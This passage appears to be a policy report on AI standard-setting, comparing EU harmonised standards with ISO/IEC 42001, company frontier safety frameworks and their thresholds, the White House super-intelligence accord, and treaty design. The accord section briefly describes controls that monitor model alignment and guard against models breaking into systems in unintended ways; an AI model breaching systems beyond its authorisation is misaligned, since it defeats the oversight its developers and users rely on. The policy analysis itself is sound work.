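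The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but most of the standards were still missing. The EU postponed the duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble cites "the delayed preparation of standards" and delays in setting up national authorities among the reasons why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The duties now apply to stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have applied.

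A committee's lateness thus helped delay a law by 16 months for one group of systems and a year for another. A company that dislikes the duties gains from every month that the standards are late, as long as legislators are willing to postpone the law. There is no evidence that any participant stalled on purpose, and the secretariat's explanations for the delay are plausible. But when legislators postpone a deadline, companies risk less by holding out the next time.

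The Commission can break a deadlock by writing its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act. This would be the unilateral move in Farrell and Saloner's hybrid. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so and might publish guidance instead, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The Commission understandably prefers to leave the work to the committee, which has more technical expertise. But the threat of common specifications does little to speed up the talks if nobody expects the Commission to carry it out.

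The formal process has not begun for general-purpose models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked CEN and CENELEC for any standards on them, according to the European Parliament briefing.

### Where EN 18286 departs from ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is easy to adopt because it follows the same layout as ISO's other management standards, so a company already certified for information security can extend its existing procedures. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic had both announced certificates by January 2025, about a year after ISO published the standard. China adopted the text as a national standard, GB/T 45081, in 2024. Companies in China and the United States can therefore work from the same management standard, while a company selling hiring tools in the EU has reason to use a different one.

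The table compares ISO/IEC 42001 with *Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, a draft European standard that CEN issued for enquiry in October 2025. The final version may differ in detail.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 (enquiry draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Organisations that provide AI systems |
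| Risk | The effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad | The probability of harm combined with its severity |
| Requirement | A need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory | A need or expectation that is stated and obligatory |
| Planning | Actions to address risks and opportunities | Actions to address risks |
| Safeguards | 38 listed controls, which the organisation may leave out if it justifies doing so | Documented measures for each essential requirement of the AI Act that applies |
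| After release | A plan for telling users about incidents | Monitoring after sale, and reporting of serious incidents as the law requires |

The definition of risk explains most of the other differences. If risk is the effect of uncertainty, it can include a chance of doing better than expected, so it makes sense to plan for risks and opportunities together. A company can weigh a small chance of a lawsuit against a large chance of profit and decide to go ahead. In the European draft, risk means only harm to people, property or the environment, so there are no opportunities to weigh. Harm can be physical, psychological or economic, and it includes interference with fundamental rights.

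When judging how severe a harm to someone's rights is, the draft also requires providers to consider how many people are at risk, whether anyone can undo the damage, and whether those affected are under 18.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society, and to consider the results when it assesses risk. But the company sets its own criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable. Under the European draft, the law sets the minimum, and "quality" means meeting the regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001, the general quality standard, also counts customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, a tool that rejects too many older applicants would be of poor quality even if the European bank using it were satisfied.

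Neither text sets a performance threshold that a system must meet. A provider following EN 18286 must set measurable objectives and verify that its system meets the legal requirements, but the draft sets no limit on, for example, how often a hiring tool may wrongly reject someone. Its annex on consulting affected people is "informative," meaning that following it is optional. A careful company and a careless one could both claim to meet parts of the standard, and telling them apart would depend on how closely an authority examined them.

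The two texts also have a lot in common. Of the 55 terms the European draft defines, 32 cite a source from ISO or IEC, sometimes with a few words changed. Even the European definition of risk has an international precedent. ISO/IEC Guide 51, on writing safety standards, defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and medical device makers have used a similar definition for years. So ISO has two traditions, one for managing organisations and one for making products safe. ISO/IEC 42001 belongs to the first, but the AI Act regulates AI as a product, so it needs the second.

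### Why the international text did not become European

The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 because of "foundational differences" with the AI Act in how each understands risk and in the purpose of its management system. The Commission checks draft harmonised standards against criteria agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and outsiders must be able to reproduce the tests. A standard that lets each company pick its own risk criteria and drop controls it considers unnecessary would have trouble meeting these criteria. Another criterion is that requirements apply to the product, not to the competence or resources of the company making it. This is hard to apply to any management standard, including EN 18286, but Article 17 of the Act explicitly asks for a management system.

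European court rulings have led the Commission to review harmonised standards more strictly, partly to avoid legal challenges. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated these standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how standards bodies produce them. Because a cited standard now counts as law, a company or campaign group can challenge the Commission for approving an international text that only roughly fits the legislation. Approving such a text carried little risk when standards were only technical references.

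In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the EU Court of Justice held that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards. ISO and IEC earn money by selling their standards, so they have a reason to be wary of a process that could require the Commission to release their texts for free. This may make it harder for Europe to adopt international standards, whatever the texts contain.

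Europe is drafting some of its AI standards jointly with ISO and IEC. According to Nannini and colleagues, JTC 21's joint drafts cover logging what an AI system does and evaluating language processing. Its own drafts cover risk management, quality management, bias and cybersecurity. This suggests Europe is more willing to share methods of recording and measuring than rules about what a company must do with the results.

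An annex to EN 18286 matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and a company can build both into one management system. The extra work should be modest for a large firm already certified to ISO/IEC 42001. A small firm that starts with EN 18286 because EU law favours it may later have American or Chinese customers who ask for ISO/IEC 42001.

### Secrecy and industry influence

Harmonised standards have legal effects, so campaigners want to know who writes them. In late 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks lobbying, complained that JTC 21 did not publish minutes or a list of participants, and that its members were bound by confidentiality rules. The Commission replied on 8 January 2025, in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, that transparency is a key principle of standards organisations and is included in CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct.

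In July 2025, the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, arguing that a few large companies dominated the work. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants reveal their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and apply rules on balance like those for its own expert groups.

The Commission's reply of February 2026 defended industry's role. Turning legal duties into technical specifications takes people who understand the technology, and most users of the standards will be companies. The rules for expert groups require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every developer of AI systems. It is hard to see how a committee could write a usable cybersecurity standard without any developers.

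The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire on the committee's balance, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Commission holds no official statistics, the public can't read the results, and "independent" may include consultants whose clients are technology companies. The number of experts is also a poor guide to who does the drafting, because a company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting, while a charity may have one person following a dozen committees.

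The EU does fund some groups to make representation in standards work more balanced. Its average yearly grants, which cover all standards work and not only AI, are €1.37 million to the consumer association ANEC, €833,000 to an environmental coalition and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, has received €1.65 million. Some of these groups have influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group for the quality and risk management standards, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental coalition seems only to follow the work from a distance.

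The secrecy is easier to establish, because the rules are public. Under CEN and CENELEC's regulations, nobody should share working documents outside the participating bodies. The code of conduct requires participants to get consent before revealing who said what. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs them. Nannini and colleagues ran into the same rules while writing a compliance guide for AI agent developers. They could cite individual clauses from only one of the seven main draft standards they covered, EN 18286, because the other six had not reached public enquiry.

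CEN and CENELEC replied that their procedure includes a public enquiry and that they had gone further than usual for AI. JTC 21 has a website and a LinkedIn group, and the trade unions' confederation coordinates a newsletter on inclusiveness, which had about 500 subscribers. These channels publicise the work but don't show which proposals the committee rejected or who opposed them. The main choices are already in the text by the time a draft reaches the enquiry, and the October 2025 measures let CEN and CENELEC publish six standards before acting on the comments.

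The Commission also argued that the court's ruling on public access would not cover drafts and minutes, because a harmonised standard has legal effects only once the Official Journal cites it. It added that disclosing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, was not fully satisfied. In a letter to the Commission's president on 30 April 2026, she noted that the court had left open whether the public interest might also justify disclosing agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

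The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, that its review of finished standards was meaningful, and that it was working to involve civil society more. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions. Two days later her office announced the outcome as *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

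The Commission did nothing improper, but the campaigners were right that the process is too closed. The Ombudsman's decision covers only the Commission, because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside the Ombudsman's remit, and its suggestions are not binding. It is still unknown whether large companies dominate JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC could let outsiders check by publishing each expert's employer and each consultant's clients, without giving away any of the texts they sell.

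## Industry norms and private consortia

Europe's formal bodies have not started writing standards for general-purpose models, so the working rules for the most capable systems come from the companies that build them. Most of these rules are in frontier safety frameworks, documents that set out the safeguards a developer would apply if its models gained certain dangerous capabilities. For example, a company might promise tighter security once its model can help a novice make a known biological weapon.

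### How a company policy becomes an industry habit

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) released a test version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind's first version came in May 2024, according to its *Frontier safety* page. The same month, governments at a summit in Seoul persuaded leading developers to promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve published frameworks. Most are American, but South Korea's Naver, the UAE's G42 and Canada's Cohere also have one.

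Some of this was imitation. In footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI credits Anthropic's policy as a parallel for two of its internal reports and Meta's framework for some of its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Anthropic (2026) says in its revision log that it wanted to give others an example to draw on. Copying a respected rival takes less work than starting from nothing, and a company can defend a familiar threshold more easily than one it invented.

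People also carry practices between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and the leading developers still recruit from one another. The companies share evaluators too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both use a test of practical virology knowledge created by two American non-profits, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Leading models score about 52 per cent on it, against about 22 per cent for human experts. A test that rivals share is closer to a de facto standard than the frameworks are, because its scores mean the same thing in each company.

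Customers and insurers can spread a practice too, as when a bank insists on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An American start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, certifies AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and also offers insurance. This pressure works best for harms that the buyer suffers. A bank loses money if a chatbot misinforms its customers, but it has no special reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger make a weapon. Legislators have therefore done more than customers to keep the frontier frameworks in place.

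### Similar words, different triggers

The table compares three companies' frameworks. The Google thresholds come from the version of September 2025. Google revised the document in April 2026.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help for actors with low to medium resources |
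| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The company, on its own judgement |
| Outside review | Required in a few cases | When the company thinks it warranted and testers are available | Where required or appropriate |

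The three companies come closest on known weapons, but Anterola and colleagues point out that they agree only in wording. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether a model passed this threshold. Each company also gathers its own evidence. In Anthropic's expert trials, Claude Opus 4 raised raw scores on laboratory protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the cutoff of 2 set in advance. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so chance could easily account for the gap between 1.97 and 2.

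The choice of baseline can matter as much as the threshold. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. Suppose that 4 per cent of novices complete some dangerous task with 2021 tools, 6 per cent with 2023 models, and 9 per cent with a new model. The new model's success rate is 2.25 times the first baseline and 1.5 times the second. If two companies had both promised to act at "double the baseline", the one using the 2021 baseline would have to act and the one using the 2023 baseline would not.

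OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks depends on what the model can do, while Google's depends on how much harm would follow. Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm as the number of attacks a year, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage per success. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage. The expected harm is $100 million. If a model raises the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected harm rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million. Releasing it only to vetted customers might cut the addition to $25 million, which could keep it below Google's threshold. It would cross OpenAI's threshold either way, because its abilities are the same. Google also gives no figure for "severe" harm, so outsiders can't check the result.

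Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It deferred the question in earlier versions of its policy and dropped the category in February 2026, though it still tests for cyber abilities.

The thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are easier to compare because both companies give numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress, if research automation plausibly explains it. OpenAI's top level, Critical, includes making a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives the example of a generation that takes four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. If automation cut that time to seven weeks, it would meet Anthropic's threshold but not this OpenAI threshold.

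Anthropic's rule applies earlier than OpenAI's but isn't stricter overall, because OpenAI's requires a stronger response. OpenAI promises to halt further development at its Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic promises security projects, extensive logging of its own AI development, and a published risk report with outside review.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, met the company's own threshold for Critical cyber abilities. It disclosed this the day after reaching the conclusion, which counts in favour of its framework. By November GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market, so OpenAI had presumably ruled Critical out, settled on safeguards or changed its rule. It could do any of these without anyone else's agreement.

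Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The scores measure only what companies had written down in 2025, so a careful company with a short document would score poorly. A hypothetical company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would score 54 per cent. Companies had copied the idea of a framework much more widely than they had copied the demanding parts.

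### What happens when a rival is less careful

The first version of Anthropic's policy promised to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from GovAI, an AI governance research institute. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It reasons that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still says it would strongly consider pausing in some circumstances.

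In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic expects some people to be upset at the move away from "hard commitments". He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't match them. This is a fair reply to the charge of broken promises, but it also means that the original promise to pause was weaker than many readers thought.

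OpenAI has a narrower escape clause. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own only if doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, it announces the change publicly, and it stays more protective than the rival. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a rival released a model with safeguards rated 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still meet the last condition. The clause prevents a complete race to the bottom, but the least careful company's safeguards still determine how far others may lower theirs.

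Companies face the same free-rider problem as the two blocs choosing how strict to be. Mengesha (2026) adds in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies prefer to stay vague because precise triggers reduce their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. He wants developers to file their planned responses to set scenarios with a public registry before a crisis, so that each knows what the others would do. Clauses that relax safeguards when a rival is careless are conditional and public, as he recommends, but they coordinate companies on weaker safeguards.

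### Competing coalitions

Companies could settle these differences in a consortium. Van Wegberg (2003), in *The grand coalition versus competing coalitions*, considers whether an industry should form a single consortium or several competing ones. A single coalition is more likely to produce one standard, but it has more members to satisfy and gives each of them more chances to delay. Competing coalitions are smaller, and their members are more willing to compromise because they fear losing to another group, but the coalitions may agree on different standards.

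The committee example from the section on formal bodies can show the size of this trade-off. Suppose a committee agrees once no more than one faction is holding out. Two factions that each hold out 80 per cent of the time then need almost three meetings on average, and four need about 37. Splitting the four into two pairs saves a great deal of time but leaves the industry with two standards. If competition also cuts the chance of holding out to 50 per cent, each pair needs between one and two meetings. Real committees trade concessions, so the gap would be smaller, but it also grows as members join.

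Separate coalitions don't always produce separate standards, since the slower group may adopt the faster group's text or borrow parts of it. The firms van Wegberg studies have an incentive to do this because their products must work together. AI developers lack this incentive, so a split among them could last much longer.

Coalitions also exclude some firms on purpose. In the research van Wegberg reviews, firms are more tempted to exclude each other the more directly they compete. The Frontier Model Forum, founded by four companies, admitted Amazon and Meta in 2024. Its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and it publishes technical reports on evaluation and safeguards, including a 2024 comparison of company frameworks. The reports describe what members do but set no minimum requirements. Smaller developers have little say in them, and no Chinese company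 helped write them.

MLCommons, a benchmark consortium, publishes a graded test of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests, and the Coalition for Secure AI publishes security guidance. In China, 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed a set of safety commitments through a domestic industry alliance in December 2024. Their promises on testing and transparency are similar to those of Western developers, but the two sides have no shared body in which to compare how they keep them.

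### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although both belong to the Forum and have published frameworks. The Accord and the Forum are thus separate American coalitions with overlapping membership.

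The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and guard against models breaking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
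3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Van Wegberg would call this accord a meta-standard, which sets conditions for a standard without filling in the details. Committees use meta-standards to agree quickly, before members commit to incompatible designs, but members can then fill in the details differently. The accord has this weakness because it names no dangerous capability level, test or pass mark. Anthropic, for example, can sign up to controls on cyber risk without having a cyber threshold.

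The companies promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and something the whole industry could join. It creates no regulatory requirements or penalties. Trump described it as morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

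The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every December deadline by hiring people and announcing a plan.

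The January standards are probably each firm's own. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's phrase "minimum internal standards for internal controls", and Stan lists it among each company's commitments. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026) likewise says the accord calls on companies to put their own controls in place. The wording doesn't exclude a shared minimum, and the promised meetings could produce one later. But no common text has appeared, and eight weeks is very little time for six rivals to write one. If there are six sets of minimum standards in February, the auditors will be checking each firm against a different set.

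### From company policy to law

GovAI describes the company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Legislators in each place took the idea of a framework from industry but used it differently.

Since January 2026, California's law has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that also covers models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that breaking one's own framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law makes voluntary promises enforceable but mostly lets companies choose what to promise. A developer can therefore greatly reduce its risk of a fine by writing "we may consider pausing" instead of "we will pause." The fine is small for companies of this size, so the publicity of a violation may matter more.

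The California statute counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An attack that caused $5 billion of damage would therefore be catastrophic under the statute but fall well short of OpenAI's definition.

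The EU asks for more. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice that the Commission published a month earlier. Signatories with the most capable models must give the EU's AI Office a risk-management framework that meets specified criteria. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could impose fines from August 2026 of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

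European rules have already changed what companies write in their safety documents. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, saying it would handle the issue through other policies. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices match California's law and the EU's Code. That framework covers "harmful manipulation". The two categories aren't identical, but regulators' requirements led OpenAI to address a topic in one safety document that it had removed from another.

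Anthropic also handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Developers now keep one framework that they control and another that the law shapes. The frameworks shaped by law are more likely to converge across companies, since every company has to answer the same questions. Convergence between California and the EU is less likely because the questions differ.

### Can industry set the standard by itself?

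The case for industry-set standards is that companies move quickly and know the technology. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, five of them in 2026, while CEN and CENELEC took 38 months to produce one management standard. Company staff can also test models that outsiders haven't seen, which is how OpenAI could report on Astra before its release. A committee that had to approve a new cyber threshold by consensus would probably not have finished by then.

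A company that can tighten its rules quickly can also loosen them quickly. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened between versions without a clear justification. Companies also tend to keep the promises that suit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found developers had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on labelling AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Customers can see labels, while weight security is expensive and mostly invisible.

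Even a company that sincerely wants strict rules has a conflict of interest, because it must decide, with little outside checking, whether its own model has crossed a line that would delay its product. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the tougher security level in the latest version but finds the new governance section thin and outside accountability limited. Anthropic's policy requires full external review only when the trust that oversees the company requests it, or when a report both covers a model past the policy's automated-research threshold and redacts important information. Accord signatories will be audited, but they may be able to choose lenient auditors.

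Chinese developers are missing from METR's list, the Forum and the accord. Even the most careful American rules would not restrain a capable Chinese model, and Anthropic's argument for loosening its commitments applies to rivals in any country. Washington's export controls and its private review of new models make it harder to bring Chinese companies in. Some American firms feel left out too, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers complained about the White House's unpublished testing framework. A norm that only six companies can read or shape may govern those six well, but it is unlikely to become a world standard.

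Anthropic, which started the practice, doesn't expect companies to establish common standards on their own. Its policy says the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. The company also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence. Asking for regulation makes economic sense because no firm can solve a free-rider problem by its own good behaviour, though a company that does so may hope to burden its competitors.

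Industry is therefore more likely to determine the format of the rules than how strict they are. Developers benefit from common vocabulary, shared tests and a familiar layout for risk reports, and they have already produced much of each. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that any company could exceed, with a shared way of measuring it. They think this is feasible for the lower cyber threshold and for automated AI research, but they find the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support a number.

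Antitrust law makes it harder for companies to agree on a shared minimum among themselves. They can agree on how to run a virology test without restricting anyone's sales, but an agreement not to release any model above some score looks like competitors jointly withholding a product, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. A 2004 statute gives standards organisations some protection from antitrust damages, but only if they use open and balanced procedures, and it doesn't cover the companies taking part.

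The current administration is unlikely to sue over meetings it called. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord, has chaired the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies. But customers, excluded rivals and state governments can also sue, and informal approval from officials doesn't bind the courts. Companies face much less antitrust risk when a statute sets the limit, because each can obey the law without making an agreement with its competitors.

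## Treaties and intergovernmental organisations

A national law can impose the same limit on every developer in a country, but developers abroad can ignore it unless they want customers there. Governments that want to bind each other need an international agreement. The strongest kind is a treaty, which creates obligations under international law for the states that ratify it. Several new agreements and organisations deal with AI, but so far none requires models to take a specific test or reach a specific score.

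### What a treaty adds to a standard

Suppose ten governments want developers to use a common method for measuring whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon. If the method is only a voluntary standard, each government can drop it whenever it becomes inconvenient. If they have all promised by treaty to require it, a government that drops it breaks a promise to the other nine, and under international law it can't use its domestic law as an excuse. The treaty usually wouldn't bind developers directly, so each government would still have to pass a law requiring the method.

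A treaty can also let outsiders check whether governments comply. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, for example, sends inspectors into chemical plants in its member states. Some treaties name a court or panel to settle disputes, so that a government accused of cheating isn't the only one to decide whether it broke the rules.

Treaties can also remove the reward for free-riding. In the earlier example of ten blocs, a strict rule takes 3 from the bloc that adopts it and gives every bloc 2, so each gets 17 if all are strict, but a bloc that relaxes alone gets 18. If the treaty also shuts that bloc out of something worth 2, such as a supply of advanced chips, it gets 16 and does better to stay strict.

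Without a penalty, a treaty of this kind tends to stay small. If two blocs sign, each gets 1, and neither leaves, because the other would then relax too and both would get 0. A third bloc gets 3 by joining and 4 by staying out, so it stays out, and so do the other seven. Scott Barrett found the same pattern in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In his model, many countries stay in a treaty voluntarily only when they gain little more from it than from acting alone.

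*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using access to the most advanced chips as an incentive for states to join an international regime. Each state would regulate its own frontier developers, an international agency would check those rules, and only states that passed could import the chips. Belfield thinks this is feasible because frontier training needs huge, visible data centres, only five to ten companies do it, and many steps in making the chips depend on one to three suppliers. Inspectors could look for undeclared training runs without seeing what a data centre was computing, by sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answered late might be busy with such a run.

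Belfield admits that the plan loses much of its appeal if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, make large data centres less necessary. It also depends on whether the countries that control the chips will sell them to a rival that complies. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report written mostly at Chinese institutions, lists export controls among the measures that leave less room for cooperation. The offer of chips may not persuade a rival to join if it regards that offer as a weapon.

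### What a treaty costs

Treaties are slow to negotiate and ratify. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, began preparatory work on an AI convention in 2019. It adopted a text in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. By late August 2026 no state had ratified it, according to Magliveras (2026). Each state ratifies under its own constitution. The United States requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 senators can block a treaty.

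Amending a treaty usually means repeating much of this process, which suits AI tests badly because they can go out of date quickly. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for example, lost its value about 18 months after its release. Negotiators can put general duties in the treaty and the tests in an annex that a technical committee updates by vote. But a state could then have to apply a test it voted against, which gives governments that distrust international bodies a reason not to join.

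Members also have to agree on how strict to be. If a treaty needs one pass mark that every member accepts, admitting less willing countries lowers that mark. Suppose the highest pass marks that five countries would accept on a refusal test are 95, 90, 85, 70 and 50 per cent. The three strictest could agree on 85, but all five could agree on no more than 50.

Michael Gilligan argued in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that this happens because every country has to adopt the same policy. If each of the five countries could bind itself to its own pass mark, all could join without lowering their standards. That would work for hiring tools but not for models that could help someone make a weapon, because the country at 50 per cent would still endanger the other four.

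Negotiators could also narrow a treaty's subject. *Moving beyond competition* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2026) studies 714 international policy documents and favours agreements on specific areas over one comprehensive agreement. The *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) finds that different rules can serve the same purpose. To reduce bias, for example, the EU relies on legal compliance, while the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN uses voluntary standards and notices to users. A treaty could therefore set the required result and let each member choose the means, but the members would need a shared way to measure the result.

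### When producers shape the agreement

Even a treaty that everyone keeps can make the public worse off. *The Political Economy of International Regulatory Cooperation* (Maggi and Ossa, 2023) finds that when producers lobby the negotiating governments, whether a treaty does so depends on whether producers in different countries want the same thing.

The invented numbers below show why. Each government counts its own producers' gains and losses twice as heavily as the public's, because only producers lobby. When governments negotiate, they also consider each other's producers.

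| | Rule on what firms may sell in the country | Rule on how firms in the country must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the public | 5 | 3 |
| Effect on home producers | −2 | −2 |
| Effect on foreign producers | −2 | +1 |
| Total effect | 1 | 2 |
| Score for a government deciding alone | 1 | −1 |
| Joint score for governments negotiating | −3 | 1 |

A rule on what firms may sell hurts every producer that serves the market, so home and foreign producers both oppose it. A government acting alone adopts the rule because it ignores the foreign producers' loss. When governments negotiate, they count that loss too and agree to scrap a worthwhile rule.

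A rule on how firms must produce hurts home producers and helps their foreign competitors. No government adopts such a rule alone, but a group of governments will adopt it together because each country's producers then face the same rule as their competitors. Maggi and Ossa conclude that when lobbies are strong enough, agreements on product standards deregulate too much, while agreements on production processes tighten the rules and raise welfare.

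Rules about what a hiring tool may do are product standards, and every vendor would probably like them looser. A duty to protect model weights from theft, or to test a model before using it inside the company, is closer to a process standard, since it burdens developers in one country and helps their competitors elsewhere. By this reasoning, a treaty on how companies develop frontier models is more likely to serve the public than one on the features of ordinary AI products. The distinction can be less clear when a large market requires safe development from everyone who sells there, because developers in all countries then share the burden and have a common reason to lobby against the requirement.

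### The WTO rule on international standards

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade already gives international standards legal weight. Members must base their technical regulations on these standards, including nearly complete ones, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate goal such as safety or national security. A regulation that follows an international standard for such a goal is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Similar rules cover conformity assessment.

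Peru used the rule against the EU in a dispute over tinned fish. The EU allowed only one European species to be sold as "sardines", while an international food standard allowed the name for other species with a qualifier such as "Pacific". In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru, but it also held that the complaining country has to prove that the international standard would be effective and appropriate. A country that objected to Europe's rules on AI management systems would therefore have to show that ISO/IEC 42001 could achieve the AI Act's goals, including the protection of fundamental rights. The EU would have a serious counterargument in the Commission's view that the two texts use different concepts of risk. The WTO rule requires governments to justify departing from international standards, but it doesn't prevent them from doing so.

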